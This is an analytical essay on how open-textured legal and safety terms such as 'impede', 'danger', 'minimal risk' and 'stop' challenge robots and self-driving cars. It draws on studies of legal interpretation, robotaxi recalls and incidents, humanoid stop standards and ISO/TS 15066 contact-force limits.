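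The remaining terms on Prakken's list appear in the detailed rules. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", and may keep left or right as much as possible when getting in lane for a turn. They may sound the horn or flash their lights only to avert a threat of danger, and may use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency. They must not make unnecessary noise. Several rules on lights depend on whether something seriously inhibits visibility. Prakken argues that even "as much as possible" needs interpretation, because the rule requires drivers to keep as far right as is reasonable in the traffic around them, not to drive right beside the kerb.

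This is a short list for a whole traffic code. Prakken explains that traffic is a "relatively simple, closed and predictable world" compared with many other areas of law, and that the legislation is modest in size and changes little. If even traffic law contains open terms, they are probably more common in the rules for less orderly places, such as hospital wards.

Counting open-textured terms also understates their effect. In Prakken's analysis, Article 5 prohibits dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and it creates an implicit exception to the specific rules whenever following one would cause danger or impede traffic. The statute outranks the regulations, so a judgment about "danger" can override any of the exact rules in them. Even a vehicle with every specific rule encoded perfectly would have to judge, each time it followed one, whether doing so was dangerous.

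Prakken separately lists some terms that are clear to people but that a vehicle would struggle to recognise. Drivers must give way to people who "move with difficulty", must not block a crossing, and must not use full-beam headlights when following another vehicle "at a short distance". They must also stop at a yellow light unless they are already so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Some of these terms seem less clear than Prakken suggests. "A short distance" is vague, and people could well disagree about whether someone pushing a loaded pram moves with difficulty.

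Words that appear on neither list can also cause trouble. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swiss case about someone who stopped at a red light, unbuckled the seat belt and buckled it up again. The Federal Supreme Court held that this had happened "while driving". In Texas, a woman who was 34 weeks pregnant was ticketed for using a lane reserved for cars carrying at least two people. The US Supreme Court had recently overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected access to abortion. She argued that the new legal reasoning about foetuses could not apply to abortion alone, so her unborn child should count as an occupant of the car. No camera could have settled that dispute, even though counting the people in a car seems an ideal task for one.

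### Measuring how open a law is

Guitton and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a law is open-textured, to find out which clauses a computer could process automatically. They used "open texture" more broadly than Waismann did, to include ambiguity, vagueness, under-specified words and contested ideas such as justice, because all of these make a law harder to turn into code.

In the main test, 20 law students from Maastricht University worked in ten pairs. Each student read about 5,000 words from four European texts: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on data protection in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The students used four questions to identify open-textured words, such as whether a word had a wide range of meanings or expressed a value. The words they agreed on appeared in 65.9% of the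 clauses in the four texts. Words from an earlier list, which only four people had worked on, appeared in 59.9%.

These percentages only loosely support the claim that robot safety rules contain open-textured terms. Guitton and colleagues chose the four texts because they expected to find many such words, and none of the texts contains rules for how a machine should move. Counting only terms that are open-textured in Waismann's sense would be even less informative, since on his view almost any word for things in the world would qualify. Guitton and colleagues concede that arguably almost every legal term can be open-textured.

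The researchers also measured how much the students in each pair agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. When the students worked alone, the average kappa across the pairs was 0.24. It rose to 0.70 after each student reviewed the words that only their partner had flagged and could accept or reject them.

Guitton and colleagues conclude that lawyers can agree about which words are open-textured. The first figure is at least as important, because it suggests that careful readers miss many doubtful words until someone else points them out. An engineer who misses one will not think to ask a lawyer about it.

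Some students may also have agreed in the later round out of deference to a partner. To check for arbitrary agreement, the researchers compared the reasons students gave in the two rounds and found that the mix barely changed. This makes careless box-ticking less likely, but the comparison would not detect a student who went along with a partner and then found a plausible reason.

The students also rated how open each word was on a five-point scale. In the second round, partners who had both flagged a word gave ratings that differed by 1.26 points on average, which Guitton and colleagues consider small. If two people picked ratings at random, with each level equally likely, they would differ by 1.6 points on average. By that comparison, the students agreed only modestly about how open a word was.

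Guitton (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, used two language models, gpt-3.5-turbo and llama-2-70b-chat, to find open-textured terms in the GDPR, and 12 annotators assessed the results. The models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed terms and false alarms, were 0.84 and 0.67. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model could do today. The annotators again agreed poorly about which terms were open-textured, which is probably the more lasting result. This disagreement also makes the models' scores harder to interpret, because the annotators' judgements were used to mark the models.

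All of this concerns which words are open-textured, while the second step of the argument is about how people apply them. Two lawyers might agree that "appropriate" is open-textured and still apply it the same way in every case they see. They might also disagree about how to apply "while driving", which neither of them had flagged as open-textured.

### One speed limit, fifty-two programs

More direct evidence comes from a speed limit, a rule that hardly seems open at all. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had programmers automate its enforcement, and Hartzog and Conti presented the work at Stanford in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Working separately, 52 programmers each wrote a program that counted violations in this record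 and issued mock tickets. Beyer's *Can We Harness AI?* (2023) adds that the programmers were computer science students and that the limit was 55 mph.

The programs used the same speeds and the same limit. Some issued no tickets, while at the other extreme, a program issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. If the sensor took a reading every second, such a program would issue 300 tickets to a driver who spent five minutes at 56 mph. A program that treated continuous speeding as one offence would issue a single ticket, and a program that allowed a small margin would issue none.

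The figure in a 55 mph speed limit is exact, but the idea of "one offence" turned out to be open-textured when programmers had to apply the limit to continuous measurements. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes how they had to decide whether each reading was a separate offence or whether consecutive readings made up one, and whether a longer spell of speeding was a more serious offence. Traditional enforcement rarely raised these questions, because an officer with a speed gun takes a reading and writes a ticket. The people who wrote ordinary speed limits had no reason to consider continuous measurement.

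The spread in the results reflects the programmers' different instructions as well as spontaneous disagreement. According to Ars Technica, the researchers divided the programmers into groups with different instructions and gave them two weeks. Robohub traces the variation to the difference between the letter of the law and its intent. The programmers also had no legal training, so they may not count as the "competent readers" that the argument requires. They do resemble the people who might turn a traffic rule into software for a robot, and those people's instructions also vary from one company to the next.

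The programs also judged a completed drive, whereas a robot can often avoid a doubtful boundary by staying well inside it. A self-driving car that never exceeded 55 mph, for example, would satisfy all 52 programs, however they counted offences. But keeping far from one doubtful boundary can take a robot across another. When Google similarly capped its cars at 25 mph, police stopped one for holding up traffic.

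### Judging the park rule

Researchers have also tested how people apply the rules that Hart and Fuller argued about. In one experiment, 200 volunteers read stories about four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park and the ban on sleeping in the station. In each story, someone broke the rule's wording, defeated its purpose, did both, or did neither. Volunteers saw a violation about 62% of the time when someone broke only the wording, and about 22% of the time when someone defeated only the purpose. People with legal training showed the same pattern.

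In both cases a substantial minority disagreed, even though the stories spelled out the facts. In a related experiment on a rule banning dogs from a restaurant, 48% of those who considered a guide dog thought it broke the rule. A designer who wanted a robot to follow the majority view on guide dogs could not learn much from that split.

Participants' answers also depended on what else researchers asked them. In an experiment with 364 people, a rule's wording counted for more than its purpose only when participants also had to judge whether the person deserved blame. Without the blame question, cases that violated only the wording and cases that violated only the purpose both averaged about 3.5 on a seven-point scale of agreement that someone had broken the rule. It is therefore risky to treat a survey as a measure of what a rule means to people.

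Most of these stories involve a mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose, which is a different problem from open texture. A third experiment came closer by using 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates messages to his phone when the law forbids sending text messages while driving. People's judgements about whether someone had broken the rule followed both the wording and the person's blameworthiness, to a similar degree. So when the wording is doubtful, people draw on a moral assessment of what happened, which is unavailable to a program that compares only the words with the facts.

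Together with the speed-limit experiment, this is fairly good evidence that people resolve hard cases differently, but not that they often disagree in ordinary life, because the experimenters deliberately chose difficult cases. Prakken expects most situations an autonomous vehicle encounters to be legally routine.

### Rare cases and scarce resources

Robots outside a fenced cell will meet unforeseen situations, and how often they do matters. Suppose a delivery robot meets one every 50,000 trips on average. A person making two such trips a day would wait nearly 70 years for the first, while a fleet making 5,000 trips a day would meet one about every ten days. These figures are invented, but they show why a company cannot dismiss a rare case as easily as an individual can. A fleet also has an advantage, because the company can send a correction to every robot after the first incident, whereas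 one pedestrian's experience does little for other pedestrians.

The fourth step of the argument is that robots lack the resources people use in doubtful cases. A person can think about what the rule is for, use common sense, ask somebody or explain afterwards. The Foresight Institute's comment on the 2009 article illustrates how much common sense contributes. Two men drink coffee at a lunch counter. The first leaves a dime for the waitress. The second slides the dime to his own place, so that it looks like his tip, and walks out. The waitress still gets the dime, the second man never picked it up, and he had no legal duty to tip. Most people are nevertheless sure that he stole something, though it is difficult to say what. The Foresight Institute concludes that a robot with formal rules needs some common-sense way of filling the gaps between them, and calls this "the hard problem of AI itself".

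That problem looked much harder in 2009 than it does now. A language model can sensibly explain the lunch counter, or what a park rule is probably for, and engineers can connect such a model to a robot. So the claim that a robot must act without these resources is too strong today. But a robot may still have too little time to use them, or its designers may not have provided them.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that officials would use discretion and would not punish every breach. In the speed-limit experiment, for example, the car went over the limit on hilly ground even with its cruise control set exactly to it, and a police officer would probably have let that pass. The paper recommends that anyone who automates one part of law enforcement deliberately keep human judgement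 in another. It is about machines that catch offenders, but machines that have to obey rules face a similar difficulty. If the people who wrote a rule counted on discretion, its text is stricter than the practice they had in mind, and a robot that follows the text exactly may behave in ways they never wanted.

A more intelligent robot would still lack the authority to settle what a rule means. A judge's decision that an electric toy car is not a vehicle can guide later cases, and somebody is answerable for it, but the same choice by a robot's software leaves the question open. Ordinary people lack this authority too, but a cyclist can talk to the park keeper, apologise and turn round, whereas a robot's operator has usually had to choose an interpretation long before any such encounter. The company that builds a delivery robot, for example, may have to choose a meaning for "obstruct" years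 before any court considers the word. *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law* (Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same predicament for organisations under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which have to interpret the law before they can design ways of complying with it.

The fourth step is easier to defend if it is weakened to the claim that a robot often has fewer of these resources than a person would in its place, and less time to use them. The size of this disadvantage will differ between a machine with a fixed list of categories and one that can stop and call a supervisor.

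### Missing facts and unsettled meanings

Weng and colleagues can also be criticised for conflating uncertainty about what a word means with uncertainty about what is happening in the world. Weng's 2011 paper explains that robots have difficulty with unstructured environments because real-world phenomena are so diverse and unpredictable, and suggests that better information about those environments may reduce open-texture risk. But if information reduces the risk, at least part of the risk must have been ignorance about the world, since more information would not have settled whether Waismann's giant cat still counted as a cat.

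The criticism matters because the argument's conclusion is about harm that better hardware cannot prevent. If a robot hits someone because its camera failed in low sun, a better camera might well have prevented the collision. Counting such failures as open-texture risk overstates the risk and may lead people to rewrite a rule when the problem is a sensor that should be replaced.

Weng and colleagues have a partial defence. The two kinds of uncertainty often arise in the same places, since a crowded street produces both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar questions about the rules. A network can also deliver instructions as well as facts. If a shared map marks a dropped kerb with the instruction "keep clear for wheelchair users", the robot no longer has to work out whether waiting there is unreasonable. However, the instruction helps because somebody has already decided how to treat the kerb,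 which a more detailed measurement of it would not have settled.

The test for telling the two apart is whether the right application of the term would still have been unsettled if the robot had known every fact. If so, the term's meaning was part of the problem; otherwise, the cause lies elsewhere.

The early Google car that detected pedestrians as columns of pixels is not an example of open-texture risk. Had it known that one of them was a police officer waving at it to stop, there would have been no doubt about how the rule on police instructions applied. The 52 programmers did face open-texture risk, because they all had the full record of the drive and still had to decide what counted as one offence. The pregnant driver in Texas is another example. So is the delivery robot waiting at a dropped kerb, since no measurement would settle whether its delay was unreasonable.

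The question works only if the facts exclude how a court would eventually rule, since otherwise nothing would ever be unsettled. They should cover the situation itself, established usage and existing decisions. Knowing that no collision will happen does not settle whether "danger" applies, because someone who crosses a motorway blindfolded and reaches the other side was still in danger. For a word like "danger", the relevant facts are how likely a harm was when the robot acted and how severe it would have been. Even when these are known, whether they amount to "danger" may remain open.

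Some incidents involve both factual uncertainty and open texture. Google's car drove at 24 mph with a queue behind it, which Californian law allowed if the low speed was necessary for safe operation. Whether it was necessary depended partly on how reliably the car could brake and steer at 35 mph, a factual question that engineers could test. It also depended on how much extra risk other people should accept to keep traffic moving, which even complete knowledge of the car would not have settled.

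A yes may indicate only ordinary vagueness, not open-texture risk. A robot may measure its distance from a child to the millimetre, yet it can still be unclear whether that distance counts as "near". To tell the two apart, an investigator also has to ask whether the people who wrote the rule or the software had considered this kind of situation. If they had, but left the boundary vague, they can define it more precisely. If they had not, a more precise boundary would probably have been in the wrong place, as with the speed limit that specified the exact miles per hour but not how to count offences.

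A "no" can also mislead, because it does not always mean the sensors are at fault. In Fuller's memorial truck example, the facts and the meaning of the word are both clear, but the rule's wording does not match its purpose.

This question makes the argument's conclusion narrower and easier to defend. Some harm or illegality will probably arise when the robot detects everything correctly but nobody has yet decided how the rule applies. Better cameras will not remove these cases, which may make up a larger share of the remaining failures as perception errors become rarer.

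## Safety terms that failed in unforeseen situations

Most of the public evidence on how safety terms fail in practice comes from robotaxis, driverless cars that carry passengers for hire. In the United States, their operators must report certain crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The reports describe faults and repairs but seldom discuss what a rule's terms mean, so readers have to work out whether knowing all the facts would have settled how the rule applied. In most of the well-known cases it would have, so they were mainly failures of perception or engineering.

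### A car that was too cautious

The incident that depended most clearly on the meaning of a word did no harm. In November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google car with a queue behind it. According to the police statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2015), the officer realised the car was self-driving only on approaching it. The officer stopped it to ask the people on board how it chose its speeds and to "educate the operators about impeding traffic".

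Prakken writes that the police judged that the car had broken California's rule against impeding traffic. However, the police department said that the car's speed was lawful (Fortune, 2015), though it still thought the speed warranted a talk about impeding traffic. In the same article, Google said that its cars had never received a ticket in 1.2 million miles of autonomous driving.

"Impede" clearly applies to some drivers, such as one who dawdles along a single-lane road while looking for a radio station. The rule's exceptions, which include one for steep hills, suggest that its drafters had in mind drivers who slow down for a temporary reason. They probably did not consider a manufacturer that capped a car's speed on every journey as a precaution, even when the car was working properly and the road was clear.

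The incident involved no misperception. The police did not say whether a standing precaution makes a low speed "necessary for safe operation", and they may not have needed to. *A need for the right speed* (2015), a set of answers from the Google project that later became Waymo, notes that the police classed the project's prototypes as "neighborhood electric vehicles". If the law held such vehicles to a low speed, the rule's exception for slowness "in compliance with law" might have covered the car anyway. The car delayed the drivers behind it, and the officer resolved the matter with a conversation.

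### Waiting for a school bus

Ten years later, the idea of impeding other vehicles contributed to a more dangerous failure, this time in the software. Texas has an unusually clear traffic rule that drivers must stop and stay stopped when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. One did so in Austin while a pupil was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

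NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company's software had a feature to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. For example, a robotaxi in front of a bus that is ready to leave moves out of the way. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. From mid-September, when Waymo deployed the release broadly, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

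Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. In November it updated the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing. It had updated all 3,067 recalled vehicles by the time it filed the recall on 10 December.

The meaning of "impede" was clear. A bus with its stop arm out is not about to leave, so a car that waits for it delays nobody. Even if the car had been in the way, the law would have required it to wait. The failures were in the engineering, because the software predicted wrongly and then ranked two duties in the wrong order.

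The feature had existed before the August release without causing this behaviour, and it began to misfire when engineers changed the component that supplied its predictions. The practical meaning of "impeding" inside a vehicle can therefore change when someone improves a different part of the program. Courts and legislatures usually change the meaning of a legal term in public, but engineers may learn of a change like this one only from the citations.

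The update did not end the violations. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives preliminary findings on one of them. At about 7:55 on a clear January morning in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" This was the right question, but the assistant, in Michigan, got the fact wrong and answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

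NHTSA (2025) told Waymo in a letter that a media report of a single incident had prompted the federal investigation. By then Austin's school district had counted 19 violations and asked the company to keep its cars off the road when pupils travel. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the district said that Waymo refused. The proposal would have reduced the company's business, but it would have worked however the software applied the term "impede". In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

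### Dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars waited when they should have moved, the opposite of their error at the school buses. A power cut had hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

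Sometimes, though, a car sent staff a request to confirm its choice before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Long delays can result even when requests only slightly exceed what staff can handle. For example, ten people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes.

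Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. A local newspaper described blocked intersections and worsening gridlock, and Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening (Fortune, 2025). The city had asked residents to stay at home, and Waymo later said it parked the fleet partly to keep out of the way of emergency vehicles.

This was mainly a failure of engineering and staffing, since the cars recognised the dark signals and the rule for crossing them was clear. A separate Fortune article (2025) cites Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who explains that automated vehicles generally stop when unsure. Stopping is usually a sensible default for one car at one junction, but when a large part of a fleet stops at once during an emergency, the waiting cars become a hazard.

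The word "safe" does not determine how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce another, even if both are known exactly. Waymo described the checks as a way of making "the safest choice", and its remedy gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively. If the checks ever caught mistakes, fewer checks slightly increase the risk at each junction but keep streets usable for fire engines. Waymo's statement includes neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot judge the trade-off. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, urged the company to be much more forthcoming about this and other incidents.

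### Pulling over after a crash

When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue, engineers want it to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. After a minor collision, the vehicle ordinarily does this by leaving the traffic lane and stopping at the roadside, which protects the passengers and keeps other drivers from hitting it.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA, the robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still struck her before stopping. The software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic while the woman was still underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that the car dragged her 20 feet (about six metres) and that she suffered severe injuries. Cruise paused its driverless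 operations on 26 October and recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November.

This was a perception failure. If the software had represented a person under the car, nobody would have needed to discuss what "minimal risk" meant, because it clearly excludes driving over her. Moving after an unclear collision was also a poor default. Staying put may hold up traffic or get the car hit from behind, but moving may kill someone underneath. Engineers can build that difference into the software without knowing in advance what the car will hit.

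The phrase "minimal risk" does not specify whose risk counts. This omission does not matter after most collisions, because moving to the roadside is better for everyone involved. In San Francisco, however, the passengers and other drivers had an interest in a clear lane, while the pedestrian needed the car to stay still. Her interest obviously came first, but small changes to the facts would make the answer much less obvious. For example, a robotaxi might knock down a cyclist who ends up lying against its front wheel, just past a blind bend, with lorries approaching. Moving might crush the cyclist's leg, but staying might expose both the cyclist and the passengers to a far worse crash. Even with perfect sensors, "minimal risk" would not settle what the car should do.

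In its recall notice, Cruise described the defect as pulling over when this "is not the desired post-collision response", but did not say when pulling over is desired. Regulators also used open wording. NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars had shown "appropriate caution" around pedestrians, a phrase that an engineer at Cruise had to turn into braking distances. The investigation followed two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people at crossings.

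Outsiders might also have got the facts wrong for longer. In its early contacts with some regulators, Cruise disclosed that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but not that it had then dragged her. According to Cruise's later summary of a law firm's review, staff had played, or tried to play, a video showing the dragging but had not pointed it out aloud. The review did not establish that they meant to deceive anyone. Anyone who classified the crash from the first account would have thought the car had done what a minimal risk condition requires.

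### When an order to stop ends

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car stopped at an intersection on 8 May when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A crash report from Austin, apparently about the same collision, gives a speed of 8 mph and mentions no injuries (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*). Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

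"Stop" ordinarily means that a driver waits until the officer signals otherwise. Here the officer was out of sight but had not signalled anything else, so the order still applied. The software in effect treated the order as lasting only while its sensors could detect the officer, which is a basic engineering failure.

A harder case arises if the officer stops a car and then runs off to help at an accident without waving it on. Neither the officer's gesture nor a general duty to obey police instructions determines when the order lapses. A human driver would probably wait a while, look around and edge forward, and other people would tolerate this. An engineer has to choose how long a self-driving car waits and what it should look for before it moves.

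Another incident that autumn involved a wordless signal. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the "traffic break", in which California highway police turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass officers doing this on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

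The car may have measured the police vehicles' positions and speeds perfectly and still have treated them as slow traffic to overtake, an error that better cameras would not have prevented. The manoeuvre's meaning was also settled, because it is an established practice that police and local drivers understand. The software lacked knowledge of this custom, which engineers can supply. Hogan did not know the custom either when first encountering it, but stayed behind the police, reasoning that an officer who swerves with flashing lights probably does not want to be overtaken. A car that could reason in this way would need engineers to specify fewer customs.

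Roadworks and floods are weaker examples, although people often mention them alongside the others. Roadworks are easy to foresee, and nobody disputes what a closed lane is. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones on freeways. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It updated the software and returned to the freeways in late June, but had similar problems in the autumn. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars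 from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard".

The flood case contains a more ordinary kind of doubtful term. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected "potentially untraversable" water and slowed down but did not stop. Ferrell (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, reports that the water swept it into a creek. The true depth and current would have made it clear that the car could not cross. Without them, its designers had to set a threshold for how likely danger must be before a car stops on a fast road, where stopping is also dangerous. They can adjust that threshold. While it worked on a full repair, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places where floods were likely.

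### Stopping a robot that has to balance

All these cars could stand still safely if their software stopped them at the right moment, but some robots cannot stand still safely. On an industrial machine, an emergency stop is typically a red button that anyone nearby can press. On a robot arm bolted to the floor, the button cuts the power and the brakes hold the joints. Cutting the power therefore also stops the motion and protects people, so for decades people working with such arms had little need to distinguish between the three.

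Cutting the power to a humanoid robot may not make it safe, because the robot stays upright only while its motors correct its balance. Without power, it starts to fall. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground would release about 600 joules in the fall, roughly as much as a 6 kg weight dropped from ten metres. A worker who presses the emergency stop because the robot is too close to someone may make it fall on that person.

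Stopping can be unsafe even for a fixed robot arm, because a gripper that loses power may drop what it is holding. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, reports that the 2025 revision of the main standards for industrial robots adds a "normal stop" for everyday use, which the robot should carry out safely, for example without letting go of its load. The normal stop is also meant to discourage workers from using the emergency stop routinely. Machine-safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop: removing power at once, bringing the machine to rest under control before removing power, and bringing it to rest but leaving the power on.

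A balancing robot could use the second method by crouching or sitting down before it switches off, or the third by standing still with its motors running. Either would be better than a fall in many emergencies, but not in all of them. If somebody's fingers are caught in a knee joint, crouching could crush them. If the control software has malfunctioned, crouching relies on the component that people are trying to shut off. Removing the power might then be the least bad choice, if nobody is standing where the robot will land.

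Here the problem is in the term itself. Even if the robot knew the position of every person in the room and the state of each of its motors, it would still be unclear which of these actions counted as an emergency "stop". As with the word "mother", things that used to occur together can now occur separately. But engineers have now noticed this particular separation, so they can decide what "stop" should mean for the balancing robots they know about.

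An international committee is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". According to the proposal, published by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards left a gap. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply in factories.

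In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft on which consultation had begun. The public summary does not define a safe stop, but it defines the machines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, explained this approach in February, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The industry could not easily agree on what a "humanoid" was because the machines have different numbers of arms and legs and some have wheels, so the committee grouped them by the hazard they share.

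Asking whether a robot "could become unstable" is a sensible way to handle an open-textured word, because the standard then covers robots with new body shapes as long as they can fall over. The test is still unclear in some cases. If a robot locks its knees when the power fails, it might stay up on a level floor but topple on a ramp. Whether it meets the test would depend on which floors the committee had in mind.

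More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and Franklin expected publication in about May 2028. After the committee agrees on a draft, it still needs wider comment and voting in ISO and then final approval. Novanta, a technology company in the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. If the final text follows that plan, each manufacturer may have to work out for itself what its robot does when someone presses the button. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid that helps in somebody's kitchen.

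### How rare these failures are

Defenders of robotaxis can reply that a few strange incidents matter little given how far the cars drive, and the figures support them. Waymo provided more than 14 million trips in 2025, according to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Potter reports that, by the company's own comparison, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put more cars on the road, and its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If passengers went back to cars with human drivers because of the school-bus violations, more people would probably get hurt.

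This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that open-texture risk makes robotaxis more dangerous than people. It is a weaker estimate of the risk itself, because it counts trips and miles, and most trips never involve a stopped school bus. At its average rate for 2025, Waymo would have made nearly two million trips in the 51 days in which it received its 12 school-bus citations, or about one citation for every 160,000 trips. Waymo says that its cars encounter "thousands" of stopped school buses a week. If that means 5,000, the rate was about one citation for every 3,000 encounters, and citations probably miss some violations. Human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, so Waymo may well have been doing better than they were even during those 51 days, but these figures can't confirm it because they don't include how many stopped buses the human drivers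 encountered.

Crash statistics also leave out conduct that is illegal or disruptive but hurts nobody. None of the school-bus violations that Waymo reported in its recall led to a collision, and neither did the closed-lane incidents behind the freeway ban. The state acted anyway because construction workers were in those lanes. Jian and colleagues regard recent violations by automated vehicles in the United States and China as consequences of large-scale deployment without adequate oversight rather than isolated corner cases. This is compatible with falling crash rates, because as fleets grow, people can see more of a failure each year even if it becomes rarer per mile.

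Cars in a fleet also repeat one another's mistakes. If one person misreads a row of cones, the police can infer little about the next driver, but seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on the same day. A failure rate averaged over many miles doesn't show how many cars will fail at the same time. This matters most in an emergency such as the San Francisco power cut, when much of a fleet faces the same situation at once.

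The public record is also a poor guide to how many failures involve an unsettled term. A company files a recall when it concludes that its product behaved wrongly, which it can do only if the right behaviour was reasonably clear. Recalls therefore consist mostly of cases in which the meaning was settled and the machine behaved wrongly. When nobody can say whether a robot did the right thing, there is no defect to report, and the incident may leave as little trace as the Google car's traffic stop, which is on record because a police department and the company each wrote about it.

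## Graded definitions of "safe"

One way to clarify an unclear safety term is to replace it with a measurement. A graded definition sets a scale for how far something meets a condition, rather than only a test for whether it does. It gives a term the "acceptable and useful range" that Weng and colleagues asked for, because a robot can be well inside the range, near its edge or outside it. Engineers have developed detailed graded definitions of safe contact between a worker and a robot arm, and of a safe distance between two cars.

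### Limits for each part of the body

ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), is a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists its four modes of operation. The robot can stand still while a person is close, let the person guide it by hand, keep its distance, or keep working as long as any collision is gentle. The last mode, "power and force limiting", needs a definition of "gentle", which ISO/TS 15066 gives in newtons (N), the unit of force. Holding up a one-kilogram bag takes about ten newtons.

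DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reproduces the limits for 29 points on the body in 12 regions. A robot may press on a trapped person's chest with up to 140 N. If the person can recoil, so that the contact is brief, the limit doubles to 280 N. The limit for the face is 65 N, with no higher limit for brief impacts.

There are also limits on pressure, such as 120 N per square centimetre on a trapped person's breastbone, because a sharp edge does more damage than a flat surface at the same force. A contact fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. The force limit is still needed because a large soft pad may press lightly on every square centimetre and still strain deeper tissue or knock the worker over.

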